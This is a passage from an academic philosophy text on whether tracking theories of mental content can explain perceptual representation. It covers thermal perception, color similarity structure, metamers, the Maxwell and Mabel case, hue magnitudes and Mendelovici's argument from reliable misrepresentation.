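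The same temperature can also produce different signals. Sensitivity to changes in skin temperature varies a hundredfold over the body, with the cheeks and lips the most sensitive and the feet the least. Receptors also respond more strongly while the temperature is changing, so a cold receptor fires faster when the skin is cooling through a given temperature than when the skin stays at that temperature. Akins calls systems of this kind "narcissistic" because their responses depend on what a stimulus means for the organism. She thinks it is more useful to ask what a sense is doing than what it represents, and she concludes that perceptual states are usually not about anything.

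Akins's standard is so strict that few biological signals would meet it. Van Westen replies that even an imperfect correlation carries some information, and that people do not usually confuse warm things with cool ones, so some later stage of processing must distinguish them. A study of mice suggests one way this could happen, since warming excites one group of nerve fibers and silences another, a combination that cooling does not produce. The exaggerated response to change might also be an early warning that helps an animal act before it gets too cold or too hot.

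These replies seem adequate to defend the claim that thermal states represent something, but they help some tracking theories more than others. In Dretske's strict sense, a feeling of coldness carries information about an object's temperature only if the background circumstances fix the object's material, the state of the skin and much else. Millikan's theory is much easier to satisfy, because it allows for frequent errors.

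Akins's view supports only part of Mendelovici's argument. If Akins is right, tracking theorists cannot assume that thermal states track a simple property of objects. But the mismatch argument also needs HOT and COLD to have contents that differ from what they track, and on Akins's view they probably have no contents at all. A lack of content is hard to reconcile with the tests of introspection and psychological role, since a person who picks up a hot mug seems to notice something about it, comes to believe that it is hot and puts it down. Most of Akins's evidence also concerns receptors, and the content of a conscious experience might depend on what the brain does with their signals.

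### Gray: people feel the transfer of heat

Gray holds that people feel heat passing into or out of the skin and do not directly feel the hotness or coldness of objects. He first argues this for objects that are not touching the skin. Someone who runs a stick over a dented surface feels the dent at the far end of the stick. But if she holds one end of a metal rod and the other end touches something hot, she feels heat at the end in her hand. A blindfolded person moving her palm near a candle feels heat growing stronger or weaker and can follow it to the flame, but Gray argues that she infers where the candle is, because she cannot tell from the intensity of the heat at her palm how far away its source is.

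He then extends the point to objects that people touch. Radiant heat from a fire and conducted heat from a mug affect the receptors in the same way and can cause experiences that feel exactly alike. If such experiences have the same content, at least about how things appear, that content must be something the two cases share, and in both cases heat is passing into the skin.

Gray's heat-flow view explains some cases that are hard to explain if experiences of hotness represent an object's temperature. If someone soaks one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. On Gray's view, both experiences can be accurate, because heat is leaving the first hand and entering the second. The view also explains why a warm object feels warmer when it touches a larger area of skin, which van Westen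 concedes is a point in its favor.

But some of the evidence counts against Gray. A probe at 21 °C draws more heat from the skin than one at 29 °C, but the cold receptors respond equally to both, so their signals are as ambiguous about heat flow as about temperature. People in a comfortable room also lose heat constantly without feeling cold, and air at 37 °C feels hot although it is no warmer than the inside of the body. Gray's theory mainly concerns objects and radiant heat, so he could treat air temperature separately. Van Westen doubts that this division makes sense, because the same receptors respond in both cases.

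If Gray is right, HOT represents what it tracks, so hotness is not a case of mismatch. He notes that his view is compatible with Dretske's and Tye's theories and with phenomenal intentionality theories, so one can accept it without taking a side on where the content comes from.

Gray recognizes that his view conflicts with how things seem to most people, who generally think that they feel the hotness of a mug. He suggests that they mistake the transfer of heat for the mug's hotness, because the hand feels the mug's surface as heat enters the skin. He considers whether thermal experiences and the beliefs they lead to are all in error, but prefers to say that both are generally accurate. The experiences correctly represent heat transfer, and the beliefs are correct because an object's hotness is a capacity to transfer heat to a normal person who touches it. An object's coldness likewise depends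 on both its temperature and its contact coefficient. It follows that a metal object at room temperature really is colder than an acrylic one, even though a thermometer would give the same reading for both.

That definition makes many everyday beliefs true, but it does not establish what people feel. Even if Gray is right that the coldness of a steel railing seems to be at the surface of the hand, it does not seem to be a loss of energy. A child who grabs the railing can tell that it is cold, but she cannot infer that energy is leaving her hand unless she has learned some physics. Gray could reply that she feels the loss without recognizing it as one. Philosophers who identify blueness with a reflectance say something similar about color, and the two replies are about equally plausible. But hotness is a weaker example than color in one respect, because people are less sure whether the quality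 belongs to the object, to the skin or to something passing between them.

### Moral properties and the self

Woodward's *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* gives a longer list of contents that people probably represent but do not track: nonvisual sensory qualities, moral properties and substantial selves. It reasons that nobody can track what does not objectively exist. Anyone who uses this reasoning has to show both that people represent the property and that nothing has it.

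A person who sees a man kicking a dog may judge that this is wrong. Her judgment might track the fact that the kick causes suffering, that it breaks a rule of her community, or that it tends to cause disapproval in people like her. None of these seems to be what she has in mind. She could believe that an act causes suffering and still wonder whether it is wrong, as people do about some medical experiments. If her judgment represents a further property of wrongness, and nothing has that property, there is a mismatch between what the judgment represents and what it tracks.

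A tracking theorist has several possible replies. Some philosophers think that wrongness exists and consists in facts about harm or human needs, even if this is not obvious to people who judge things wrong. Others think that moral judgments express attitudes and do not represent anything. The theorist could also say that the concept of wrongness, like the concept of a unicorn, gets its content from simpler concepts. According to Pautz, Mendelovici includes goodness and badness among the basic contents that conscious thoughts have because of their phenomenal character, so she would probably reject this last reply. But that claim is part of her own theory, so it is not independent evidence against tracking theories.

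The case of the self is harder to assess. A substantial self would be a single thing that has a person's experiences and persists as they change. The thought a person expresses with "I" presumably tracks a human organism or its brain. People can follow stories in which two characters swap bodies, which suggests that they do not think of themselves simply as organisms. Still, a thought can be about an organism even if the thinker is mistaken about what she is, just as people thought about water long before they knew its chemical makeup. Introspection also helps less here than with color. David Hume reported that when he looked inward he found only particular perceptions, never a self that had them.

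Both cases are weaker than color or hotness. Each depends on a separate dispute about what exists, and it is less clear that either representation has a simple content that does not match what it tracks.

### Shape, where the two seem to match

Shape is the best example of a property without this mismatch. When a person looks at the round tomato, the shape she seems to see is plausibly the one her visual system tracks. Pautz uses this apparent match to defend tracking theories against the argument from color, although he does not accept those theories himself. If roundness is a real property of the tomato that people represent by tracking it, the simplest and most uniform hypothesis may be that redness is too. The red quality would then be a reflectance, despite appearances.

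There is some reason to treat color and shape uniformly, since one visual experience presents the tomato as both red and round, but the two properties differ in relevant ways. People can detect shape by both sight and touch, and can check one sense against the other. Gray points out that no other sense corroborates thermal experience in this way, and the same is true of color. Perceiving shape also supports inferences about the tracked property itself. Someone who sees that a tile is square can work out that two such tiles placed side by side will form a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. She cannot draw comparable inferences about wavelengths from seeing that the tile is red, or about heat flow from feeling that it is cold.

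One can also argue for uniformity in the opposite direction. Mendelovici holds that a generally accurate representation is one that represents the same thing it tracks. If so, a match between the roundness people see and the roundness they track shows that their experience of shape is accurate, but not that tracking gave the experience its content. A phenomenal intentionality theorist can say that experiences of color and shape both get their contents from phenomenal character, and that only the experiences of shape fit the world. Uniformity therefore favors neither side until we have decided what explains the match.

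### Whether a few mismatches are enough

How much a mismatch counts against a tracking theory depends on what the theorist claims. If the claim is that every simple representation gets its content from tracking, one clear counterexample refutes it, even if shape and many other cases fit. If COLD represents a simple felt quality but tracks heat flow, then tracking something is neither sufficient nor necessary for representing it.

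She could instead limit the theory to representations of things such as shapes, animals and liquids, and leave colors and felt temperatures to another account. Tracking theorists already make an exception for complex representations, such as UNICORN, but an exception for BLUE and COLD would need a different justification. As far as anyone can tell, BLUE tracks a reflectance in much the same way as ROUND tracks roundness. She would have to find a further condition that ROUND meets and BLUE does not, and that condition would then help determine content. If she added it only to avoid the counterexamples, there would be little reason to believe it.

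A limited theory could still be valuable. It might explain how people think about horses and how frogs detect prey, the kinds of case tracking theorists have discussed most. But it would no longer explain aboutness in general in terms of physical relations, which was the main attraction of tracking theories. It would also need to explain how a single experience of a red, round tomato can get its contents from two sources.

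Mendelovici draws a stronger conclusion than the mismatches alone can support. As Stratman explains, she thinks they show that tracking theories are false but not why. Her explanation is that tracking is the wrong kind of thing to produce intentionality, even where the tracked property matches the content. Further mismatches involving hotness, wrongness and the self would not establish this, because tracking might determine content in some cases and not in others. She needs a separate argument about what tracking can do, and it has to apply to shape as well as color.

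## Structural mismatch: when similarities do not line up

The arguments from color and hotness each depend on a description of one quality, such as the simple blue that seems to cover a cup, and a critic can reply that the description is wrong. Another form of the mismatch argument needs no such description because it relies only on how colors resemble one another. Purple looks more like blue than like green. If these colors are the properties that color vision tracks, then the tracked properties should resemble one another in the same way. Keith Campbell, C. L. Hardin and Barry Maund argued that they do not, and Adam Pautz later used this point to argue against tracking theories.

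The argument relies on the principle that identical things stand in all the same relations. If the butler is taller than the cook and the murderer was shorter than the cook, then the butler is not the murderer, and a detective can know this without knowing anything else about either of them. Similarly, if the similarities among colors differ from those among reflectances, one can show that colors are not reflectances without deciding whether colors are simple.

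### Three lights

Lights of a single wavelength give the easiest example. Light at about 420 nanometers looks violet, light at 580 looks yellow and light at 680 looks red. Violet and red look more like each other than either looks like yellow, but they are the furthest apart physically:

| Pair | Difference in wavelength | Difference in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Violet and yellow | 160 nm | 197 THz |
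| Yellow and red | 100 nm | 76 THz |
| Violet and red | 260 nm | 273 THz |

No other scale of this kind would help. If f is any function that always rises or always falls with wavelength, then

|f(420) − f(680)| = |f(420) − f(580)| + |f(580) − f(680)|,

so violet and red still come out furthest apart. Wavelengths form a line, while hues form a circle on which violet leads through purple back to red. A theory on which people represent the wavelengths of these lights would therefore get the similarities among the contents wrong. Strictly, this shows only that at least one of the three colors differs from its wavelength. But a theorist who gave up the identity for violet would have little reason to keep it for yellow and red.

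A person who compares the lights seems to be comparing colors in front of her, which counts against the objection that only the experiences are similar, not the colors they represent. Even Byrne and Hilbert, who think that colors are types of reflectance, accept in *Color realism and color science* (2003) that the colors themselves stand in these relations.

### Why surfaces are harder to compare

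Most things people see are surfaces, and a surface's reflectance is a curve across the spectrum rather than a single wavelength. A purple surface may reflect plenty of light at both ends of the spectrum, and if it does, it has something physical in common with a red surface. The example of the three lights therefore cannot by itself show a mismatch for surfaces.

The eye also discards most of the information in the curve. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each kind adds up light from a broad range of wavelengths, so two surfaces with different reflectances can produce the same three responses. Color scientists call such surfaces metamers. In the imaginary example below, light comes in only four wavelengths. L cones give these the weights 0, 1, 3 and 2, M cones give them 0, 2, 3 and 1, and S cones give them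 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Surface | 450 nm | 500 nm | 550 nm | 600 nm | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Under white light that is equally strong at every wavelength, A and B look exactly alike, although A reflects most where B reflects least. C has nearly the same reflectance as A but looks a different color. If a lamp gave off twice as much light at 600 nanometers as at the other wavelengths, the L response would be 3.6 for A and 2.8 for B, and the two would no longer look alike.

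Metamers may be uncommon in nature, as Byrne and Hilbert note, but they show that a shade of color cannot be one particular reflectance. At best it is a type, or set, of reflectances that may have little else in common. In *Experiences Are Representations*, Pautz raises a similar problem with ordinary objects by comparing typical reflectances of purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. The ball looks much more like the grapes than like the leaf, but he finds that by any natural measure its reflectance is no closer to the grapes' and if anything closer to the leaf's.

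Karen Neander accepts that the similarities among color representations do not mirror those among reflectances, which creates a difficulty for her theory. She has a special rule for analog systems of representation, in which the similarities among the representations do mirror those among the things represented. The rule assigns contents to the whole system at once, so a state can represent something that never occurred while the system was evolving. Color representations are not covered by this rule. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that some neon shades, and perhaps some ordinary ones, may never have occurred while color vision was evolving, and that Neander's theory cannot explain how people represent them. Neander discusses David Hume's example of a missing shade of blue but thinks it too far-fetched to matter.

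### Unitary and binary hues

Colors also differ in whether they look mixed. Matthen, in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience*, calls a hue "unique" if people do not experience it as a mixture of other hues, and lists four for people with ordinary color vision: unmixed blue, yellow, red and green. Pautz calls these hues unitary. The other hues are binary. Every orange, for example, looks both reddish and yellowish. With a little practice, people agree closely about the proportions and might describe a certain purple as 60% reddish and 40% bluish. They do not see reddish greens or yellowish blues, except perhaps in some unusual experiments.

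Leo Hurvich described a kind of experiment in which an observer adjusts one of two mixed single-wavelength lights until the mixture looks yellow without any trace of red or green. Nobody could adjust the lights to produce an orange without any trace of red or yellow. Hardin argued that if orange and yellow were physical properties, some physical difference would have to explain why orange is always a mixture and yellow need not be, and he found no such difference outside the nervous system.

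According to the opponent-process theory of color vision, the explanation is that two neural channels combine the responses of the cones. In a simple version,

red–green signal = L − M,

yellow–blue signal = (L + M) − S.

A positive red–green signal makes a thing look reddish, and a negative one makes it look greenish. A positive yellow–blue signal makes it look yellowish, and a negative one makes it look bluish. A unitary hue results when one channel is at zero and the other is not, which can happen in exactly four ways. Nothing looks reddish green because a channel cannot be above and below zero at once. The theory also explains the greenish afterimage people see when they look away from something red as the result of the red–green channel rebounding below zero. In an example from *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* (Pautz 2006), a red–green signal of +0.6 and a yellow–blue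 signal of −0.4 predict an experience that is 60% reddish and 40% bluish.

The formulas are too simple to explain why violet looks reddish, so fuller versions let the S cones contribute to the red side of the first channel. Cells between the eye and the cortex do add and subtract cone responses, but Pautz acknowledges that their activity does not match the curves the theory requires, and that cells in the visual cortex do not fall into two distinct classes. More recent work has found that people's choices of pure blue, yellow, red and green vary independently of one another from person to person, which is surprising if two shared channels produce all four. Pautz's argument does not require this theory, but it does require that some internal process helps determine which hues look mixed.

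### Taste, smell and pain

Taste provides several mismatches. The sweetener aspartame is one of four stereoisomers, molecules that contain the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Only aspartame is sweet, and one of the others, which differs from it at a single point in the molecule, is bitter. Very different substances can also taste alike. Quinine and caffeine are complex organic compounds and Epsom salt is a simple mineral salt, yet all three are bitter. If tastes are the chemical properties that the tongue detects, very similar properties can correspond to opposite tastes and very different ones to the same taste.

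Pautz argues that this pattern is typical of the senses. He calls it "bad external correlation" combined with "good internal correlation", meaning that similarities among experiences match similarities among brain states much better than they match similarities among stimuli.

| Sense | Stimulus | Experience | Brain activity that fits the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | the ball's reflectance is no closer to the grapes' than to the leaf's | the ball looks more like the grapes | patterns in visual area V4 |
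| Smell | R-limonene is chemically closer to R-carvone than to citral | R-limonene smells like citral | patterns in the posterior piriform cortex |
| Speech | the delay before the voice starts grows smoothly | "da" changes suddenly to "ta" at about 30 milliseconds | a similarly sudden change in the neural response |
| Loudness | the intensity of a simple tone rises tenfold | the tone sounds about twice as loud | total neural activity |
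| Pain | an electric shock doubles in strength | the pain more than doubles | firing rates in several cortical areas |

The smell result comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study by Howard and colleagues, who compared people's ratings of odors with patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, part of the brain's system for smell. Odors that evoked more similar patterns smelled more alike. Limonene, for example, has a ring of carbon atoms, as R-carvone does and citral does not, but limonene and citral both smell of citrus while R-carvone smells of mint. Limonene's pattern was closer to citral's than to R-carvone's.

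The results on color and smell support the argument better than those on perceived intensity. Perceived intensity often follows a power law, ψ = kI^a, where I is the strength of the stimulus and ψ is how strong it feels. The exponent a is about 0.3 for the loudness of a tone, so a tenfold increase in intensity multiplies loudness by 10^0.3, or about 2. The psychologist S. S. Stevens put it at about 3.5 for electric shock, so doubling the current would make the pain about eleven times as strong. Currents of 1, 3 and 4 units would produce pains of about 1, 47 and 128 units, so the middle shock is closer to the strongest in current but closer to the weakest in pain. However, the order of the shocks is the same on both scales, and physics does not require us to measure a shock by its current rather than by some power of it. Pain also presumably tracks disturbance in the body, which need not be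 proportional to the current that causes it. For color and smell, no simple change of scale would bring the similarities into line.

Newer research on smell complicates the claim about bad external correlation. In 2023, Brian Lee and colleagues published a neural network that predicts a molecule's smell from its structure. On 400 molecules outside its training data, the network's descriptions were closer to the average of a trained human panel than the typical panelist's were. Chemical structure therefore contains the information needed to predict similarities among smells. But the network learned from human descriptions of odors which molecular features matter, so its success does not show that a chemist who knew nothing about human noses would group the molecules the same way.

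Researchers also make choices on the neural side of the comparison. They can search for a brain area whose patterns match people's judgments, and they must choose how to measure similarity between patterns. The good match in V4 is therefore somewhat less impressive than if V4 were the only place to look. Still, no area's patterns had to match, and the brain's response is a plausible cause of the similarities people notice.

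Naive realists may have another explanation for a match between brain states and experiences. They think that colors and smells are objective qualities of things and that perception reveals them. The philosopher Bill Brewer suggested to Pautz that, if so, evolution might have given people similar brain states for detecting similar qualities. *In Defense of the Armchair* likewise argues that such findings fit easily with what naive realists already believe about colors. Pautz answers that similarities among brain states depend on the chemistry of the stimulus, the receptors and the wiring behind them. Even if limonene and citral shared an objective citrus quality, that would give no reason to expect these chemically different molecules to produce similar brain states.

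### Maxwell and Mabel

Pautz's best-known argument concerns two perceivers who track the same property but process it differently. Pautz calls them Maxwell and Twin Maxwell in the 2006 paper, and Twin Maxwell is called Mabel in later discussions. Maxwell is an ordinary human. Mabel's species has the same cones, but small accidents in its evolution made the wiring behind them slightly different. Both look at a square in normal light.

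| | Maxwell | Mabel |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance of the square | same as Mabel's square | same as Maxwell's square |
| Response of the cones | same as Mabel's | same as Maxwell's |
| Red–green channel | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Yellow–blue channel | +0.5 | 0 |

Pautz first argues that Maxwell and Mabel have different experiences. If the channels help determine how mixed a color looks, the square looks orange to Maxwell and pure red to Mabel. Their behavior also supports this conclusion. A second surface might put Maxwell's channels in almost the same state as the square does, but give Mabel a slight yellow signal that the square does not. Mabel would then be less inclined than Maxwell to group the two surfaces together, which would be odd if they saw the same colors.

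Pautz then argues that tracking theories imply that Maxwell and Mabel have the same experience. On Dretske's theory, Maxwell's state and Mabel's state both have the function of indicating the square's reflectance. On Tye's, the same reflectance would cause both states under optimal conditions. Pautz compares the two perceivers to a mercury thermometer and an electrical one, whose internal states differ but indicate the same temperature. Replying that conditions are optimal only for Maxwell would be as arbitrary as saying that only one of Chalmers's two communities sees the apple correctly.

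The argument's target is Dretske and Tye's combination of a tracking theory with intentionalism, the view that the properties an experience represents determine its phenomenal character. Someone who accepts tracking but rejects intentionalism can say that Maxwell and Mabel have different experiences with the same content. To use the case against that person, one has to show that Maxwell and Mabel represent different colors. Their judgments are some evidence of this, since Maxwell would say that the square has some yellow in it and Mabel would say it has none.

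The Brains Blog's *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* objects that the argument works only against theories on which a state's content is determined by its cause. On Millikan's theory, content also depends on how an animal uses the state. Pautz includes her theory in his list and stipulates that the two species are equally fit, so plausibly the same surfaces must be present for both to succeed. But he also needs Maxwell and Mabel to behave differently enough to show that their experiences differ. The more their behavior differs, the more easily a theorist like Millikan can say that the two states have different uses and therefore different contents. The case works best against her theory if the differences in sorting are real but don't affect survival.

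Another response is to let content depend on both the tracked property and the state's internal role. Pautz objects that nobody has given a simple rule for calculating a color from these two factors. Some later theories try to supply one by matching internal structure to the structure of the colors.

### Hue magnitudes

Hardin's objection works only if nothing in reflectances corresponds to the difference between mixed and unmixed hues. Byrne and Hilbert reply that something does, if one groups reflectances in the right way. They propose that color experience represents surfaces as having proportions of four "hue magnitudes", which they call R, Y, G and B. For example, it might represent a tomato's total hue as 80% R and 20% Y.

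They define the magnitudes by how much the light that a surface would reflect, under a light with equal energy at every wavelength, would stimulate each kind of cone. If the light would stimulate the L cones more than the M cones, the surface has some R, and the greater the difference, the more R it has. If the M cones would respond more, it has some G. It has some Y if the L and M responses together exceed the S response, and some B if they fall short of it. Three imaginary surfaces show how this works:

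| Surface | L | M | S | L − M | (L + M) − S | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 5 | 3 | 10 | +2 | −2 | 50% R, 50% B |
| Blue | 4 | 4 | 11 | 0 | −3 | 100% B |
| Green | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 100% G |

Purple resembles blue more than green does because the purple and blue surfaces both have some B. Purple is binary because it involves two magnitudes, and this particular green is unitary because it involves one. These are all facts about how the surfaces would reflect light, whether or not anyone was looking. Byrne and Hilbert admit that such groupings would not interest a physicist, but point out that rubies would have had the same type of reflectance if humans had never evolved.

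Byrne and Hilbert answer the claim that reflectances cannot have the structure of colors by finding respects in which the similarities among reflectances approximately match those among colors. But one can find such respects for almost any set of objects. The things that would fit through a particular front door form an objective group, yet nobody would group them together without having the door in mind. In a commentary published with Byrne and Hilbert's article, Matthen similarly objects that one can define color categories physically only by referring to the tuning of the cones and the way the visual system combines their responses, whereas one can define shapes and sizes without mentioning eyes.

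This may not matter for the claim that colors are physical, since a property can be real without being interesting to physicists. It matters more for a tracking theory, which has to explain why people represent these magnitudes and not others. Suppose we define a second set of magnitudes to fit Mabel's wiring, so that the square is half R and half Y by the human definitions but entirely R* by hers. Both descriptions are true of the square, and any surface that fits one fits the other. Maxwell's state and Mabel's state both occur in response to those surfaces, so what the states track does not explain why the square looks mixed to Maxwell and unmixed to Mabel.

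In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Eric Thomson suggests Dretske could say that later neurons extract different information from the same cones. But if a surface is half R and half Y exactly when it is entirely R*, then a state that carries one piece of information also carries the other. Dretske would need something besides the information to choose between them, and the obvious candidate is how each visual system processes that information.

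Byrne and Hilbert's own account of magnitudes supports the same conclusion. Suppose one stick is three feet long and another is two feet long. If a reader is told "a is three feet long" and "b is two feet long", they can conclude that a is longer. They could not conclude this if told only that a has the actual length of the first stick and b that of the second. Both descriptions attribute the same lengths but represent them differently. Likewise, even if color states represent types of reflectance, the similarities people notice may depend partly on how the brain encodes those types. Byrne and Hilbert can accept this because they are defending a view about color and do not find any existing naturalistic theory of content convincing, but a theorist who wants tracking alone to explain content cannot accept it.

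Actual people differ in their color vision too. In a 1968 study of 50 people with normal color vision, Hurvich and colleagues found that the wavelength that looked pure green ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers. Much of this variation comes from pigments in the lens and retina, so it is not quite like the difference between Maxwell and Mabel. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that many people misperceive exact shades but usually see green things as green. They also concede that people have no good reason to call any particular chip pure green.

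The structural argument is therefore a serious problem for theories on which color vision tracks reflectances and tracking alone determines content. It is much weaker if color vision tracks dispositions to cause experiences. Purple and blue things have similar dispositions because the experiences they cause are similar, so a theorist who took this view could avoid the structural mismatch. She would still face the qualitative mismatch, since the blueness of the cup does not seem to involve anyone's experiences.

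## Reliable misrepresentation: being wrong the same way every time

The arguments from color, hotness and similarity are meant to show that some perceptual states represent something other than what they track. Mendelovici's companion argument requires only that this could happen. Suppose that nothing has the colors people see. Then a person who looks at a ripe tomato sees a redness that is not there, and she will make the same mistake with the next tomato. Mendelovici calls this "reliable misrepresentation", which means getting things wrong in the same way in the same kinds of circumstances. She argues that tracking theories rule out the most natural cases of it, and that a theory of content should not rule them out.

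### Reliable but not valid

Statisticians call a test reliable if it gives much the same result each time the same person takes it, and valid if it measures what its users want it to measure. Mendelovici's example is the SAT, which American colleges use to predict how well applicants will do. Some critics think it predicts this badly, but students who take it twice usually get similar scores. If the critics are right, the scores must depend on some other steady fact about students, such as their hours of preparation or their parents' income. Similarly, a reliable misrepresentation tracks one property and represents another.

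Mendelovici's 2016 paper gives a definition in three parts. A representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism O if and only if:

1. R represents P.
2. Whenever O uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
3. These attributions reliably occur in the presence of some type of state of affairs.

The definition is relative to an organism because the same representation might be accurate elsewhere. If nothing on Earth had colors but things on an otherwise identical planet did, only the people on Earth would be mistaken. The second condition allows some true thoughts about color. Even if nothing is red, a person can correctly think that red is more like orange than like blue, or that a certain cup is not red.

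Other kinds of error lack at least one of these features:

| Kind of error | Example | Does it recur in the same circumstances? | Is the representation otherwise mostly accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional error | taking a cow on a dark night for a horse | not regularly | yes |
| Hallucination | seeing a dagger in an empty room | no | yes |
| Illusion | a disk looks smaller when large disks surround it | yes | yes |
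| Reliable misrepresentation | seeing a tomato as red, if nothing is red | yes | no |

Mendelovici compares hallucinations to a computer fault that spoils a few SAT scores, and illusions to the lower scores of students whose first language is not English. A generally valid test could have both problems. Reliable misrepresentation is like a test that never measured scholastic aptitude.

Philosophers also use "reliable" for something closer to accuracy. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, takes two such senses from Peter Godfrey-Smith. An animal's Cartesian reliability is the probability that p is true given that the animal believes p, and its Jamesian reliability is the probability that it believes p given that p is true. A mouse that runs from every shadow has low Cartesian reliability about cats but high Jamesian reliability, because it rarely misses a cat.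 If nothing is red, people's judgments that things are red have zero Cartesian reliability, and their Jamesian reliability is undefined because there are no red things to detect. These judgments would be reliable only in the sense of being consistent.

### How each theory excludes the natural cases

Consistent representations are useful even when they are inaccurate. If your car always looks red to you, you can find it in a parking lot by looking for something red, whether or not it is red. Mendelovici gives a similar example about taste. Suppose that nothing is really sweet or bitter, but sugary things taste sweet and many poisonous things taste bitter. People would still eat the right things, because they only need the two groups to taste different.

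A representation this useful will probably persist from one generation to the next, and it will have a strong causal connection to whatever sets it off. Mendelovici calls cases of reliable misrepresentation with these features "clean". Color vision would be a clean case if nothing had edenic blue and BLUE, the representation from the argument from color, represented edenic blue but reliably responded to a range of reflectances.

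Optimal-functioning theories cannot describe color vision as reliable misrepresentation. On these theories, BLUE represents whatever it corresponds to when it helps its owner to survive or flourish. It helps people find blue cars and cups, and on those occasions it corresponds to a reflectance. The theories therefore assign it that reflectance as its content, so the experience is accurate. To avoid this result, a theorist would have to say that seeing colors never helps anyone. The theories do allow for a representation that is consistently wrong and of no use to its owner, but it is hard to think of a realistic example.

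On teleological theories, a representation's content depends instead on the conditions in which it helped its owner's ancestors. BLUE presumably responded to reflectances in them too, and this helped them, so its content is again a reflectance. But conditions can change after content is determined. Suppose that things once had edenic colors, which people's ancestors detected, and that the colors then disappeared while the same internal states went on responding to reflectances. People would still represent edenic blue and would be wrong every time. This would not last, because natural selection would eventually favor the states for responding usefully to reflectances, and BLUE would come to represent a reflectance. In a clean case of reliable misrepresentation, by contrast, ancestors and descendants could all make the same mistake.

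A teleological theory also allows for flukes. By chance, there might never be nectar in one direction from any beehive, while something in the surroundings regularly made bees dance as if there were. Mendelovici also discusses a suggestion from a reviewer of her 2016 paper that a mechanism might do its job by accident. For example, a chameleon that fails to match its surroundings might look so pitiful that a passerby moves it to a surface it does match. A false representation might similarly produce the right result in an abnormal way. But if this happened regularly enough to count as reliable, selection would favor the new arrangement, and the content would change as before.

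Fodor's theory works differently because it concerns how one causal connection depends on another. For BLUE to represent edenic blue, it must be true that if edenic blue did not cause BLUE, reflectances would not cause it either. One common way to evaluate this conditional is to consider the possible world most like ours in which edenic blue does not cause BLUE. If nothing has edenic blue, that world is the actual one, where reflectances do cause BLUE, so the conditional is false.

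Fodor could reply that a causal law can hold even if it has no instances. It might be a law that unicorn horn makes poisoned water safe to drink, although there are no unicorns. Perhaps there is a similar law that edenic blue causes BLUE, and the connection between reflectances and BLUE depends on it. Mendelovici finds this needlessly complicated. The connection between reflectances and BLUE seems at least as strong as the one between horses and HORSE, but it would have to depend on a connection that has never operated. There is also little reason to think that a visual system evolved to respond to reflectances would respond to edenic blue if it existed. One version of the theory, which Fodor gave in 1990, rules out the case because it requires the represented property to have actually caused the representation.

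Mendelovici argues that each theory ties accuracy to what she calls nonsemantic success, meaning that a state works well in some way other than being accurate. The state might be useful to its owner, occur in the conditions in which it helped the owner's ancestors, or result from an especially strong causal connection. In tracking theories, these conditions, or others of the same type, determine content, so a state cannot be wrong when they hold. Every error must then involve some further defect, such as bad light. That is true of the cow on a dark night, but in a clean case of reliable misrepresentation, nothing is wrong except that the representation is false.

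### Heaviness and the moon

Mendelovici's first reason for allowing clean cases is that they might explain people's behavior. A person can recognize a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, and can tell lead from wood by lifting it. But she may also wrongly infer that a three-kilogram dictionary would be hard to lift on the moon, where it weighs only about 5 newtons, compared with about 29 on Earth.

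One explanation is that the feeling of heaviness represents an intrinsic property of the dictionary but tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. The representation is consistent, so it helps her recognize things, but it is also false and leads her to expect the dictionary to be just as heavy on the moon. Mendelovici claims only that a theory of content should not exclude this explanation in advance, not that it is correct.

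A tracking theorist can explain the same behavior by supposing that the feeling of heaviness accurately represents how hard the dictionary is to lift on Earth. The person also falsely believes that things are equally hard to lift everywhere, a natural belief for someone who has never left Earth. Nanay's account of action gives this alternative some support. To lift an apple, an animal must represent the apple's weight in a way that guides how much force it uses. Nanay argues that this involves a relation between the apple and the animal, and that selection favors representing such relations accurately, even though it often favors false alarms about other things. This does not refute Mendelovici's explanation, because the state that guides the hand may differ from the conscious feeling of heaviness. But the example gives a tracking theorist little reason to worry unless there is separate evidence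 that the feeling represents an intrinsic property.

### From seeing red to the existence of red things

The second reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to show that the properties people represent exist. Mendelovici sets out the following argument:

1. I have experiences of redness.
2. Some of these experiences occur in nonsemantically successful conditions.
3. If I have experiences of redness in such conditions, then something is red.
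4. Therefore, something is red.

A person can know the first premise by introspection. The second requires some observation, but hardly anyone would deny that seeing colors is useful. The third follows from a tracking theory. Anyone who knew the theory was true could therefore settle a long dispute about color without examining colored objects, such as tomatoes, or deciding what it would take for a tomato to be red. Mendelovici thinks this is the wrong kind of evidence. To find out whether Bigfoot exists, people should look for Bigfoot or for large footprints, not ask whether their thoughts about Bigfoot are useful.

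She compares her argument with one that Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, gave about water. His target is the combination of two views. One is externalism, on which the concepts a person has may depend on her environment. The other is that people can know what they are thinking without investigating the world. The two arguments line up as follows:

| Boghossian on water | Mendelovici on redness |
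|---|---|
| I have the concept of water. | I have experiences of redness. |
| (no corresponding premise) | Some of them occur in nonsemantically successful conditions. |
| If I have the concept of water, then water exists. | If I have such experiences in such conditions, then something is red. |
| Therefore, water exists. | Therefore, something is red. |

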